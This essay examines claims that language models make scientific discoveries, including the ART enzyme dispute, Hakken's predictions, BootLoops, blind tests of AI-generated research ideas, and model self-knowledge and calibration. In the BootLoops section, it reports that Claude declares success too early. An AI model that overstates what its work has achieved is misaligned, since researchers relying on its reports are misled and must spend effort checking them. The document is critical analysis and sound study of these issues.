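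ART is very different from fish oil or borrowed tails because Claude found a pattern in raw data and did not have to combine statements from separate articles. There is also no causal claim yet, since nobody knows what ART does.

The laboratory results are modest. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team first reexamined other researchers' 2022 measurements of the RNA produced while a phage infected bacteria, and found that the repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and found small RNAs again. The team has not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these RNAs to make DNA.

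According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed novelty only for features of the wider system, including the repeats and the unknown protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* cites Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

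### The Copenhagen group's claim

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude.

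In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 measurements. Over three years of working with Claude, he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes.

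Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. The first statement doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. If his drafts and analyses are as old as he says, his group found the system first, and Claude's result was new to the literature but not to everyone in the field.

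Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He offered two explanations. Either information about his research had somehow entered Claude's training data, or the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests. He considered the second more plausible.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Anthropic's researchers chose which family of enzymes to search for, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The first author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. But Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and ran the laboratory experiments. With the complete instructions and the logs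 of all the copies and any earlier searches, readers could see how much the researchers steered Claude.

The first explanation is harder to test. A transcript can show that Claude examined the repeats, but not whether something in its weights made repeats next to this enzyme seem especially interesting. A third possibility is that both groups found the same pattern because it was in public data. As CNN notes, research groups often reach the same result independently.

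The dispute resumed in November, when Anthropic reported on *vaults*, hollow protein structures found in the cells of animals and plants. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), and phages. Researchers had seen similar gene sequences but had not shown that the proteins could form vaults. Mestre said that he had been using Claude to develop a program that models how such proteins assemble, and he found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its own.

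Whoever had the idea first, the vault experiments are more informative than those on ART because the vault results include failures. Claude helped choose 44 genes, which the researchers put into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced proteins the team could purify, and seven of those (16% of the genes tried) formed vault-like structures. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments. The biochemist Edward Marcotte considered the laboratory confirmation more substantial than the list of candidates, which fitted earlier research.

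### One and a half million predictions

*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Sony AI that predicts links no article has yet reported. The system descends from Swanson's A-B-C method, but it also predicts the type of link, such as "decreases the expression of". A gene's *expression* is how actively a cell uses it.

Hakken starts from a network of about 7.1 million relationships between 254,806 genes, drugs, diseases and other items, taken mostly from published articles. One part of the system analyzes how the connections around a pair of items have developed over the years. Another part, a language model with 7 billion weights, receives 20 sentences about each item. None of these sentences mentions both items, so the text cannot simply state the link.

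The researchers trained Hakken on relationships published by 2020 and tested its predictions against later ones. Its F1 score, averaged over all types of relationship, was 51.2%, compared with 51.0% for an earlier version without a language model. The newer version found more of the true relationships but also made more false predictions. When the score gave more weight to common relationships, the newer version scored 73.7% and the earlier one 78.0%. So most of Hakken's success seems to come from the network of published findings, and only a little from the language model.

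The test was also easier than finding links from scratch. There are over 32 billion possible pairs in the network, and at most one in 4,500 has a recorded relationship. Yet random guesses on the test had a weighted precision of 18%, meaning that about 18% of them were right. The test pairs must therefore have been far more likely to be related than ordinary pairs.

Besold and colleagues also trained the system on relationships published by 1990, 2000 or 2010 and checked how many of the next decade's findings it predicted. It did much better than when they shuffled its scores at random, though it did somewhat worse on findings further in the future. These tests have a leakage problem, because the language model came out in 2024 and its training text probably included many of the findings it was supposed to predict. The researchers consider leakage very unlikely but admit they can't exclude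 it. Leakage probably doesn't explain most of the success, since the version without a language model did about as well in the 2020 test.

### Three predictions in the laboratory

For the laboratory tests, the researchers began with genes related to ageing, and Hakken produced 1,543,297 hypotheses above its confidence threshold. A selection program kept those with a plausible mechanism. Experts in the genetics of ageing then read these along with Hakken's explanations, which were typically chains of two to four known relationships. They chose three hypotheses they found interesting and relevant, and an outside laboratory tested them.

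| Prediction | What the laboratory did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 affects the expression of BAMBI | Made cells produce more p53, the protein encoded by TP53 | BAMBI expression rose |
| RAF1 decreases the expression of TNF | Treated cells with a RAF1 inhibitor | TNF expression rose |
| SOAT1 affects the activity of STAT3 | Stimulated SOAT1 by loading cells with LDL, a carrier of cholesterol | No effect on STAT3 |

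Besold and colleagues count the first two as confirmed. In both cases the laboratory changed the proposed cause and saw the effect change, and the change appeared again in a second experiment. Besold and colleagues call the increases consistent but do not give their size in the main text, so it is hard to tell how much they would matter in a patient.

The first prediction was easy to satisfy because either a rise or a fall in BAMBI would have counted. The direction matters for medicine. If p53 lowers BAMBI, losing p53 could help a tumour grow by raising BAMBI, which blocks a signal that suppresses tumours. If p53 raises BAMBI, it may instead be restraining that signal. The paper leaves both possibilities to future studies, although BAMBI rose in its own experiment.

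The second prediction did specify a direction, that RAF1 decreases TNF, and it is less clear whether the experiment supports it. The rise in TNF would fit the prediction if the inhibitor blocked RAF1, as it is supposed to. But the laboratory also found more phosphorylated ERK, the active form of a protein that RAF1 normally helps switch on. The researchers took this as a sign that the inhibitor had activated RAF1, which such drugs are known to do in some cells. If so, more RAF1 activity went together with more TNF, the opposite of what Hakken predicted. The experiment does support the weaker claim that interfering with RAF1 affects TNF.

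Three tests also provide very little evidence about the rest of the list. With two successes out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 9% to 99%. That range applies only to hypotheses that experts would choose for testing, and their judgement may have contributed more to the successes than Hakken's scores did.

The experiments also had no comparison group of three pairs that the same experts had chosen without Hakken. The protein p53 controls many genes, so a randomly chosen gene might also have responded to it. If 30% of such pairs responded in this kind of experiment, at least two of three would do so 22% of the time. The results are therefore reasonable evidence for a link between TP53 and BAMBI, weaker evidence for the predicted link between RAF1 and TNF, and hardly any evidence about the other 1.5 million hypotheses.

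### What a clean test needs

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that programs searching the literature should compare claims and the evidence for them, not just look for words that occur together. A reliable test of a language model also has to rule out leakage, where the model has already been exposed to the answer.

First, the model's training text and any search tool it uses need the dated cutoff that Bekhuis proposed for text-mining software. The researchers would also have to keep their drafts out of chatbots that might train on them, which would have avoided much of the argument over ART. Publication after the cutoff is not enough if the finding had already circulated among colleagues or appeared in a conference talk.

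The researchers should also keep the complete prompt, everything else they gave the model, and any articles it found itself. Ideally, somebody who doesn't know the answer would write the question and choose the references. In the cf-PICI case, researchers could have run the co-scientist with and without the 2023 paper. If it ranked the same hypothesis first without the paper, that would be much stronger evidence that it could work out the role of the tails. The model would need a training cutoff before 2023, since otherwise it might remember the paper.

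Once the model has proposed a link, someone needs to search for earlier statements of it in other languages, dissertations and tables of measurements, as well as in the main text of articles. For example, a large survey of genes that respond to p53 might list BAMBI only in a data file, and Hakken's network would probably miss it. The search should also cover each part of the chain separately, to show whether the link was recalled, composed or unstated.

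All the model's suggestions have to count, including those that nobody tests. A laboratory that can't afford to test them all can decide in advance to test the highest-ranked ones or a random sample, and test ordinary pairs in the same way for comparison. If 10% of ordinary pairs and 30% of the model's pairs show an effect, the laboratory would need to test about 60 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. This is expensive, but the vault team tested 44 genes, and automated laboratories can run far more experiments.

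Finally, the researchers should register the prediction before the experiment, in a dated record that they can't change later. They should specify the cause, the effect, the direction, the kind of cells, and how large a change would count as success. For RAF1, they would also have had to specify how the laboratory would check that the inhibitor had blocked the protein. A rise in TNF alongside more active ERK would then have counted as a failed check, and the laboratory would have had to lower RAF1 activity another way before anyone could call the prediction confirmed.

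## BootLoops and blind tests of generated research ideas

A calculation is easier to check than a claim about a gene, because someone else can repeat it without growing cells. Wide reading might also help most with calculations, because physicists, statisticians and ecologists sometimes face the same mathematical problem under different names, and few people know all three fields. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, built a project around such overlaps in 2026, using Anthropic's model Claude.

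### From particle collisions to evolutionary trees

Physicists use *Feynman integrals* to predict what happens when particles collide. Each integral gives the contribution of one pattern of interactions. Many are so difficult that physicists only estimate their values point by point. According to UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, Schwartz first had Claude write code for one type of Feynman integral. Claude went through the scientific papers and wrote software that solved 30 of these integrals, including 15 that nobody had solved before.

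*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the toolkit that grew out of this work. A person sets the target, and Claude plans the calculation and runs the programs it needs. If no program can do a step, Claude writes one and tests it on cases with known answers. The programs compute every number, so Claude's arithmetic errors can't affect the result, although a badly chosen calculation still can. Claude's weights don't change between problems, but the collection of programs grows. The Feynman integrals alone required about a hundred new ones.

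Similar calculations occur in many sciences, and Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, credits Claude with finding connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Reportedly, experts chose from about 400 candidate problems, and the work produced 36 manuscripts. The manuscripts cover 18 fields and took three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*.

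One of the connections was to *Bayesian evidence*, a number that statisticians use to compare explanations. It is the average probability that an explanation gives to the data, taken over all the values its unknown quantities might have. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. For a particular sequence of ten tosses with seven heads, the evidence is

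∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 1/1320

One way to get this answer is to reduce the integral to simpler ones. Integration by parts shows that it equals 3/8 of the integral of θ⁸(1 − θ)². That integral equals 2/9 of the integral of θ⁹(1 − θ), which equals 1/10 of the integral of θ¹⁰. The last integral is 1/11. Particle physicists have developed programs that use such relations to reduce thousands or even millions of Feynman integrals to a small set. Feynman integrals can take the same mathematical form as the evidence for many statistical models, so the physicists' methods work on both.

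Statisticians usually estimate the evidence for realistic models by trying many random values. With 10,000 random values of θ, the estimate for the coin would typically be off by about 1%. That is often accurate enough, but such estimates can never show that two explanations have exactly the same evidence. According to UA.News, Schwartz and the evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards calculated in one manuscript that two possible patterns of relationship among humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have exactly the same probability. If so, the data they used don't favor either pattern, and any difference between random estimates for the two is noise.

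BootLoops also uses *interval arithmetic*, which numerical analysts have used since the 1960s to carry a proven limit on rounding error through every step of a calculation. Schwartz illustrates it with a well-known sequence that starts with 2 and −4 and continues by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/*x*ₙ + 3000/(*x*ₙ*x*ₙ₋₁)

The exact value of *x*₁₀₀ is very slightly above 6. A computer working with 16 digits returns 100, because the rounding errors grow about 17-fold at each step, and nothing in the output shows that the answer is wrong. Interval arithmetic with 16 digits returns an infinitely wide range instead, so the user knows the calculation needs more digits. With 300 digits, it returns the right answer and a guarantee of its accuracy.

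Schwartz uses exact methods like these to recheck published numbers. For example, US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, and the regulations drop the decimals from a site's three-year result instead of rounding. A result of 70.9 therefore becomes 70, which meets the limit, instead of 71. The rules also discard digits in earlier steps, so the toolkit repeats the whole calculation from the monitoring data to measure the effect.

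### Sunspots and star ratings

One of the manuscripts reportedly applies *survival analysis*, a set of statistical methods from medicine, to sunspots. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when they lose touch with some of them during the study. Astronomers have a similar problem with sunspots, because the Sun's rotation carries each spot out of sight from Earth within about two weeks.

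Suppose astronomers follow ten spots. Four fade on day three, three go out of sight on day five, and one of the remaining three fades on day eight. The standard method multiplies the fractions that survive each time some fade, counting only the spots still in view. Six of ten survive day three and two of three survive day eight, so an estimated 6/10 × 2/3 = 40% last beyond day eight. Treating the three spots that went out of sight as faded would give 20%, and leaving them out altogether would give 29%.

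The method assumes that spots going out of sight are as likely to last as those still in view. This assumption often fails in medicine, because patients may leave a study when they get worse. It may hold better for sunspots, because the Sun's rotation carries them out of view whether or not they are decaying. A borrowed method can therefore suit its new field better than its old one, but someone has to recheck its assumptions.

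Using survival analysis on sunspots is method transfer if nobody had done it before, but it doesn't establish a causal link by itself. For example, it could show that large spots last longer than small ones, but nobody can enlarge a sunspot to see whether it lasts longer.

The Medicare study borrows from computer science. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, rates private plans from one to five stars. It groups plans with similar scores, and the boundaries between the groups are called *cut points*. A common way to keep the scores within each group close together is to minimise the sum of their squared distances from the group's average.

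Suppose four plans score 60, 64, 66 and 70, and a program has to put them into two groups so that the sum of squared distances from each group's mean is as small as possible. A common shortcut is to keep merging the two groups whose merger increases the sum least. It first joins 64 and 66, then adds 60 or 70, for a total of about 18.7. The best grouping is 60 with 64 and 66 with 70, for a total of 16. The shortcut can't find it because it never separates scores it has joined.

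A program that checks every possible grouping will find the best one. With 500 plans that all have different scores, there are about 2.6 billion ways to place four cut points, few enough for a computer to check. Schwartz writes that an exact calculation can settle whether a published Medicare cut point is the best one by the programme's criterion. UA.News reports that the manuscript's cut points could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion from 2025 to 2027.

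The claimed saving would be a causal effect of changing the cut points, but it is not a new causal link. Medicare's rules already make payments to insurers depend on the ratings, and the study calculates how much those payments would change. The estimate also depends on the assumption that insurers would have behaved the same way under different cut points. Neither the sunspot study nor the Medicare study is therefore the kind of causal discovery Patel asked for.

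Another of the manuscripts comes closer. According to NDTV Profit, it analysed 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and found evidence of *gene conversion*, in which a cell copies one stretch of DNA over a similar one. This is a claim about what caused a pattern in the data. But biologists already knew about gene conversion, so the general link was recalled, even if the evidence for it is new.

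### Correct but unremarkable

Schwartz says that no ingredient of his methods is new. He describes the project as filling in the "convex hull" of human science. If existing results were pins on a board, the convex hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Wolf used a very similar image, manifold filling, to criticise language models. Schwartz sees filling the hull as an opportunity, because the area is enormous and, for many pairs of fields, hardly anyone knows both.

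Researchers had already worked on some of the pairings. In 2009, Shaowei Lin, Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu published a paper on the evidence integrals of certain statistical models, and one BootLoops program uses methods from that paper to calculate evidence exactly. Many of the other programs also implement methods that researchers had published but never released as code, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many of the transfers were new. The programs are still useful, and they resemble Swanson's work on magnesium, which gave people a reason to use an idea that was already in print.

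Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* describes many of the connections as technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. In one case, Claude produced a mathematically precise ecological model, but an ecologist said the finding would probably "be met with a shrug". According to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*, a specialist had to reframe the question.

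The project also needed experts to judge whether its results were right. NDTV Profit reports that Schwartz admits he can assess Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with them in fields he doesn't know. This is a serious weakness in a project that covers 18 fields. Schwartz's *vibe physics* describes his work with Claude on an earlier physics paper, which took more than 110 drafts. He found the model impressive, but sloppy enough that he needed his own knowledge to evaluate its work.

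His other, more practical complaints are that Claude declares success too early, misjudges how long tasks will take and sometimes works through a long calculation instead of writing a faster program. It also tends to rely on older, frequently cited research, according to UA.News. A search that relies on such research is likely to connect well-known results and miss neglected ones, such as Vosgerau's report on magnesium.

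Outsiders have published few detailed assessments of the results. UA.News, summarising coverage in Science News, reports scientists' warning that BootLoops needs substantial human oversight and expert evaluation. It calls the 36 manuscripts preprints, papers that researchers circulate before a journal's reviewers have approved them. The main BootLoops paper gives results only for the Feynman integrals and one other calculation, and refers readers to companion papers on the project's website for the rest. Anthropic funded the project, and Schwartz is a visiting researcher there, though he writes that the company does not endorse the results.

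Readers can check some of the work without trusting Claude or Anthropic. The calculation outside particle physics concerns a *Watson integral* that depends on several rates. When two of the rates are equal, the integral can equal a product of two complete elliptic integrals, which are well-known functions. Schwartz asked whether a formula of that type exists for any choice of rates.

The general Watson integral can't equal a product of two complete elliptic integrals. A complete elliptic integral satisfies a differential equation of order two, so a product of two of them satisfies one of order four. The simplest equation for the general Watson integral has order five and doesn't factor into equations of lower order. A program originally written for Feynman integrals found this equation and proved that no simpler one exists. Anyone can confirm the identity behind it by differentiating, without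 a language model. The result is good evidence that a tool from one area worked in another.

### Blind comparisons with human ideas

BootLoops had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude suggested better ideas than well-read scientists would have. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a blind comparison in one field, language model research. They recruited 49 researchers to write one project proposal each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate proposals on the same topics, then used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the source from the writing.

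Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which proposals came from people. On a scale of 1 to 10, the human proposals averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI proposals 5.64. When a researcher, rather than a program, chose the best AI proposals, the average was 5.81. Both differences from the human score were statistically significant. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 compared with 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

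The human proposals were probably not their writers' best. Most writers came up with an idea for the study instead of submitting one they had been developing, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. In a test of the reviewers' consistency, they agreed on which proposals were good only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To produce the AI proposals, the model generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. A model may therefore run out of new ideas quickly, at least when it gets the same request every time.

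In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke was unimpressed by a finding that AI ideas are "more novel". He thought the ideas were just more random than people's, as if someone had filled in the blanks in "do X with Y", and not promising. Reviewers who read only a proposal can't easily tell whether a surprising idea is good, because nobody has tried it yet.

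In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned proposals from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other researchers then reviewed the finished work without knowing where the idea had come from.

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI ideas lost the advantage they had as proposals, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. This supports Goedecke's criticism and means that a high novelty score for an untested proposal is weak evidence that a model has found anything.

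An idea can also look new because the reviewer doesn't know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for existing papers that each of 50 AI-generated research documents might have come from. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased the method of an earlier paper or borrowed heavily from one. The writers of those earlier papers confirmed the matches. The documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at finding the copying.

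The right question for deciding whether a link was recalled is "where has somebody done this before?", because it sends the reviewer to the literature, whereas "how new does this seem?" tests the reviewer's memory. As in the dispute over ART, though, a match doesn't prove that the model copied.

These studies used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how good ideas from the best models in late 2026 would be. The ideas were also all about computer science, where a researcher can often carry out a project in a few weeks with a computer. Testing medical ideas the same way would require laboratories and patients.

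### Why models seldom volunteer a connection

Schwartz set the targets for BootLoops, and Si and colleagues asked for every proposal they got. A model that suggested a useful connection unprompted would be closer to what Patel had in mind. Several writers have suggested why models seldom do this.

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), points out that people's minds keep working when they have no task. Someone may think of a clever reply hours after a conversation, or notice a connection unrelated to what they were thinking about. A language model produces text only when somebody runs it, usually on a specific task. Its weights also stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from its own thoughts. Gwern compares this to a form of amnesia and knows of no one with that condition who produced a major new idea.

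He proposes a "day-dreaming loop" as a remedy. A program picks two stored facts or ideas at random and asks a model to find a connection that isn't obvious. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program saves the best results and can pair them with other ideas later, so it doesn't need to try groups of three.

The plan assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. Gwern expects almost all pairs to be useless and guesses that the process might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use of the model. Limiting the search to topics the user cares about would save money, but it might also exclude the distant connections that make the search worthwhile.

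The critic would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one pair in 100,000 contains a valuable link, and the critic accepts 90% of the valuable pairs and 1% of the others. Out of ten million pairs, it would accept 90 valuable links and about 100,000 worthless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand accepted links would be valuable. For half of them to be valuable, the critic could accept only about one in 110,000 worthless pairs.

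BootLoops supports part of Gwern's account. Matching methods with problems from other fields is a search through pairs, and it found useful ones. But Schwartz started from a set of working methods instead of two random facts, which makes the search much smaller. Claude's weights also never changed, and the improvement came from saving programs outside the model. A system with fixed weights can therefore build on its earlier work, as long as that work is saved outside the model.

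The evidence from BootLoops is less favourable to the critic. Schwartz doesn't trust Claude to judge what is interesting, and specialists did much of that judging. A program can check whether an integral is right but can't easily check whether an ecologist will find the result interesting. Gwern may be right that judging puns is easier than inventing them, but for research in an unfamiliar field, judging may be harder.

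Goedecke gives the usual reply to the objection that models can only recombine, which is that people do the same. He then considers two things that models might be missing. One is experiments, since some discoveries begin with a surprising event in the physical world. The other is software that gets a model to search its knowledge well, like the software that already helps models write code.

Goedecke saw mathematics as the strongest counterexample to the first suggestion, because it needs no laboratory, yet models had produced no interesting new results in it. The unit distance proof has since removed that counterexample. BootLoops is further reason to think methods can transfer without new experiments, since most of its known projects use calculation, published data or both. Experiments matter more for causal links, as the yeast study showed.

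The BootLoops results fit Goedecke's second suggestion better. The toolkit gives Claude tested programs, records of earlier work and a way to try ideas immediately, and Claude produced many usable connections with it. But Schwartz didn't compare these results with those of the same model without the toolkit, or with random pairings of methods and problems. He also used newer models than the ones Goedecke was writing about, so better models may explain part of the success.

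Goedecke's analogy shows why a comparison with random pairing would help. If a random number generator sends its output to a program that recognises primes, the two together will find primes, but that doesn't make the generator good at mathematics. About one ten-digit number in 22 is prime, so a generator that produced primes one time in three would be doing better than chance. Similarly, a model deserves credit for a connection if it finds good ones more often than random pairing would.

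It is also possible that models already produce many good links that nobody follows up. Millions of people ask chatbots about medicine and science, and most of them have no laboratory and no reason to search the literature. Someone could get a correct suggestion about a rare disease, find it plausible, and have no way to test it. The 2023 quip on Marginal Revolution that models had probably made connections nobody had asked for is close to this idea.

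The selection of 36 manuscripts from about 400 candidates gives it some support. Schwartz had far more suggestions than specialists could develop in three months, and some of the rest may also have been worth pursuing. But in the blind tests, ideas that impressed reviewers became less impressive after people worked on them, so a large collection of unchecked suggestions may contain few that would succeed.

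Researchers could find out by testing a random sample of the suggestions that nobody has pursued. If a reasonable number succeeded, more checking would produce more discoveries. If almost none did, the models would need a better way of finding links, and more suggestions would mainly create work for the specialists.

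## What a model's account of its own limits is worth

Testing a sample of a model's suggestions could take a laboratory months, but asking the model whether it can find new connections takes seconds. The answer is often that it can only recombine its training text.

A reader posted one such reply in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, below Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics. The reader was sure that AI could find hidden links between fields, though a person might have to choose which two fields to connect. They had already used ChatGPT and Claude to connect a model of asset prices with models of film revenues and 19th-century novels. But when they discussed the question with Claude, it wrote, "after some back and forth", that truly new links between fields come from a personal history, in which a person meets ideas in a particular order and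 for reasons nobody could have planned. A language model has only a body of text, Claude wrote, processed in a way that erases the order. Claude added that a model can approximate the products of many such histories but "cannot have one".

Swanson found the fish oil link by looking for terms that two sets of titles had in common, a procedure Bekhuis described in a few sentences. Swanson's life may explain why he tried it, but someone with a different life could have followed the same steps. This weakens Claude's argument that a personal path is valuable because nobody could derive it from "any specifiable objective".

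Whether Claude's reply should also count as testimony depends on where the reply came from, even though a model might seem to be in the best position to know what it can do.

### Where such a reply can come from

A model's account of its own limits may come from text about earlier models. Essays like Wolf's and questions like Patel's are common on the internet, and a model learns to continue such text. The training text was also written before anyone had used the new model, so its descriptions of language models are mostly of weaker ones. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites Robert Long's 2023 discussion of this problem. Training teaches models to reproduce text from sources such as the internet, not to make accurate statements about themselves.

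A model can describe itself correctly without examining anything inside itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is right, but the model could have learned it in training.

A model's account of its limits may also come from the later training that turns it into a chatbot. If the people or programs scoring its answers prefer modest ones, the model will learn to give them, whatever it can do. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in exercises about their internal states. Versions built on the same networks but trained not to refuse requests did better, so later training can change how a model answers questions about itself even when the original training was identical.

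A model's answer about its limits can also come from the conversation it is having. In its reply to the reader, Claude mentions the philosopher Merleau-Ponty and an idea that stuck with a nineteen-year-old in 1966. It calls these part of the personal path "you're describing", so they seem to be details from the reader's life. Claude adds that the conclusion fits everything "the day's argument" had been building toward. A reader who had spent the day arguing the opposite might have received the opposite conclusion. Anyone could check this by asking Claude the same question in new conversations, with neutral wording and with wording that leans each way.

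Finally, the reply could come from access to the model's own workings. For that, something inside the network would have to reflect how well it can connect distant fields and also influence the answer. Only then would the reply be evidence that people don't already have. Otherwise, it repeats what people wrote about older models, what the model's developers rewarded or what the reader had just told it.

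### How much the reply should change anyone's mind

Let T be the claim that a model can only recombine, and let S be the event that the model says so. By Bayes' rule,

P(T|S) = P(S|T) P(T) / [P(S|T) P(T) + P(S|not T) P(not T)]

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to T, the claim that a model can only recombine what it was trained on. They think the model would say "I can only recombine" with probability 0.9 if T were true and 0.8 if T were false, because its training text and its later training both favour the modest answer. Hearing that answer should raise their probability of T only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, so it is very weak evidence for T.

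The result depends on how far apart the two probabilities are:

| Chance of the reply if it is true | Chance of the reply if it is false | Probability of T after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% |

In the second row, a model's claim that it can do more than recombine would be more informative, because that answer is rarer. The claim would have a probability of 0.1 if T were true and 0.2 if T were false, so it would lower the probability of T from 50% to 33%. But a model trained to sound capable might give that answer equally often in both cases, and then the claim would leave the probability of T unchanged.

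Asking Claude repeatedly does not help much. If ten independent witnesses all gave the modest answer, and each had a 0.9 probability of giving it if T is true and 0.8 if T is false, the probability of T would rise from 50% to about 76%. But the answers of ten copies of Claude are not independent, because the copies share the same weights and training. Models from different companies also share much of their training text.

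These probabilities are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure them, researchers would need to ask models they already knew could find new links, and others they already knew couldn't. For narrower questions, such as whether a model's answer to a trivia question is right, they can check thousands of cases.

### Knowing which answers are right

A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early models (T5, BART and GPT-2) and found that they were poorly calibrated on questions with factual answers. They then tried to correct this by fine-tuning the models and by adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

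In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and on judging whether statements were true. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both their accuracy and their calibration. The researchers also had a model with 52 billion weights answer trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, then judge whether its own answers were right. In another experiment, they trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question.

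Predicting its own success accurately doesn't prove that a model has access to its own workings. Some questions are hard for every model, so a model could learn to give low estimates for questions about obscure people without using any information about itself. A better test is whether it predicts its own success more accurately than a different model can. Kadavath and colleagues also tried this, and *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes their results as mixed but generally positive.

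Good calibration is useful whatever its source. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 90% sure that viscous blood causes Raynaud's attacks and 80% sure that fish oil makes blood less viscous. A researcher can then see which link to check first. If the model's errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that both links are right. This is not the chance that fish oil helps, because a chain can fail even when both of its links are right.

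Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for both. Researchers also measure calibration on questions whose answers they know, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on causal links that nobody has tested.

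### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has access to its own workings by having models predict each other's answers. They also asked a model to predict some property of its own answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second letter of its answer if asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without a chain of thought. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate session and checked the prediction.

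Without special training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same behaviour. They then tested all the models on types of prompt that had not been in this training. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Training on more examples didn't close the gap between a model's predictions of itself and another model's predictions of it.

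The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. The retrained model's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly adjusted to the change.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model briefly simulates itself. If asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally reach "Fuji" and then take the "u". The question about where Russ's spouse was born has the same structure, but here the bridge is the model's own unwritten answer.

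If they are right, a model can only predict answers short enough to work out in a single pass through its layers. Their other results fit this. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of their own answer, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be favourable. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answers under pressure from a user. Llama got 74.5% of these predictions right, and GPT-4o got 76.5%.

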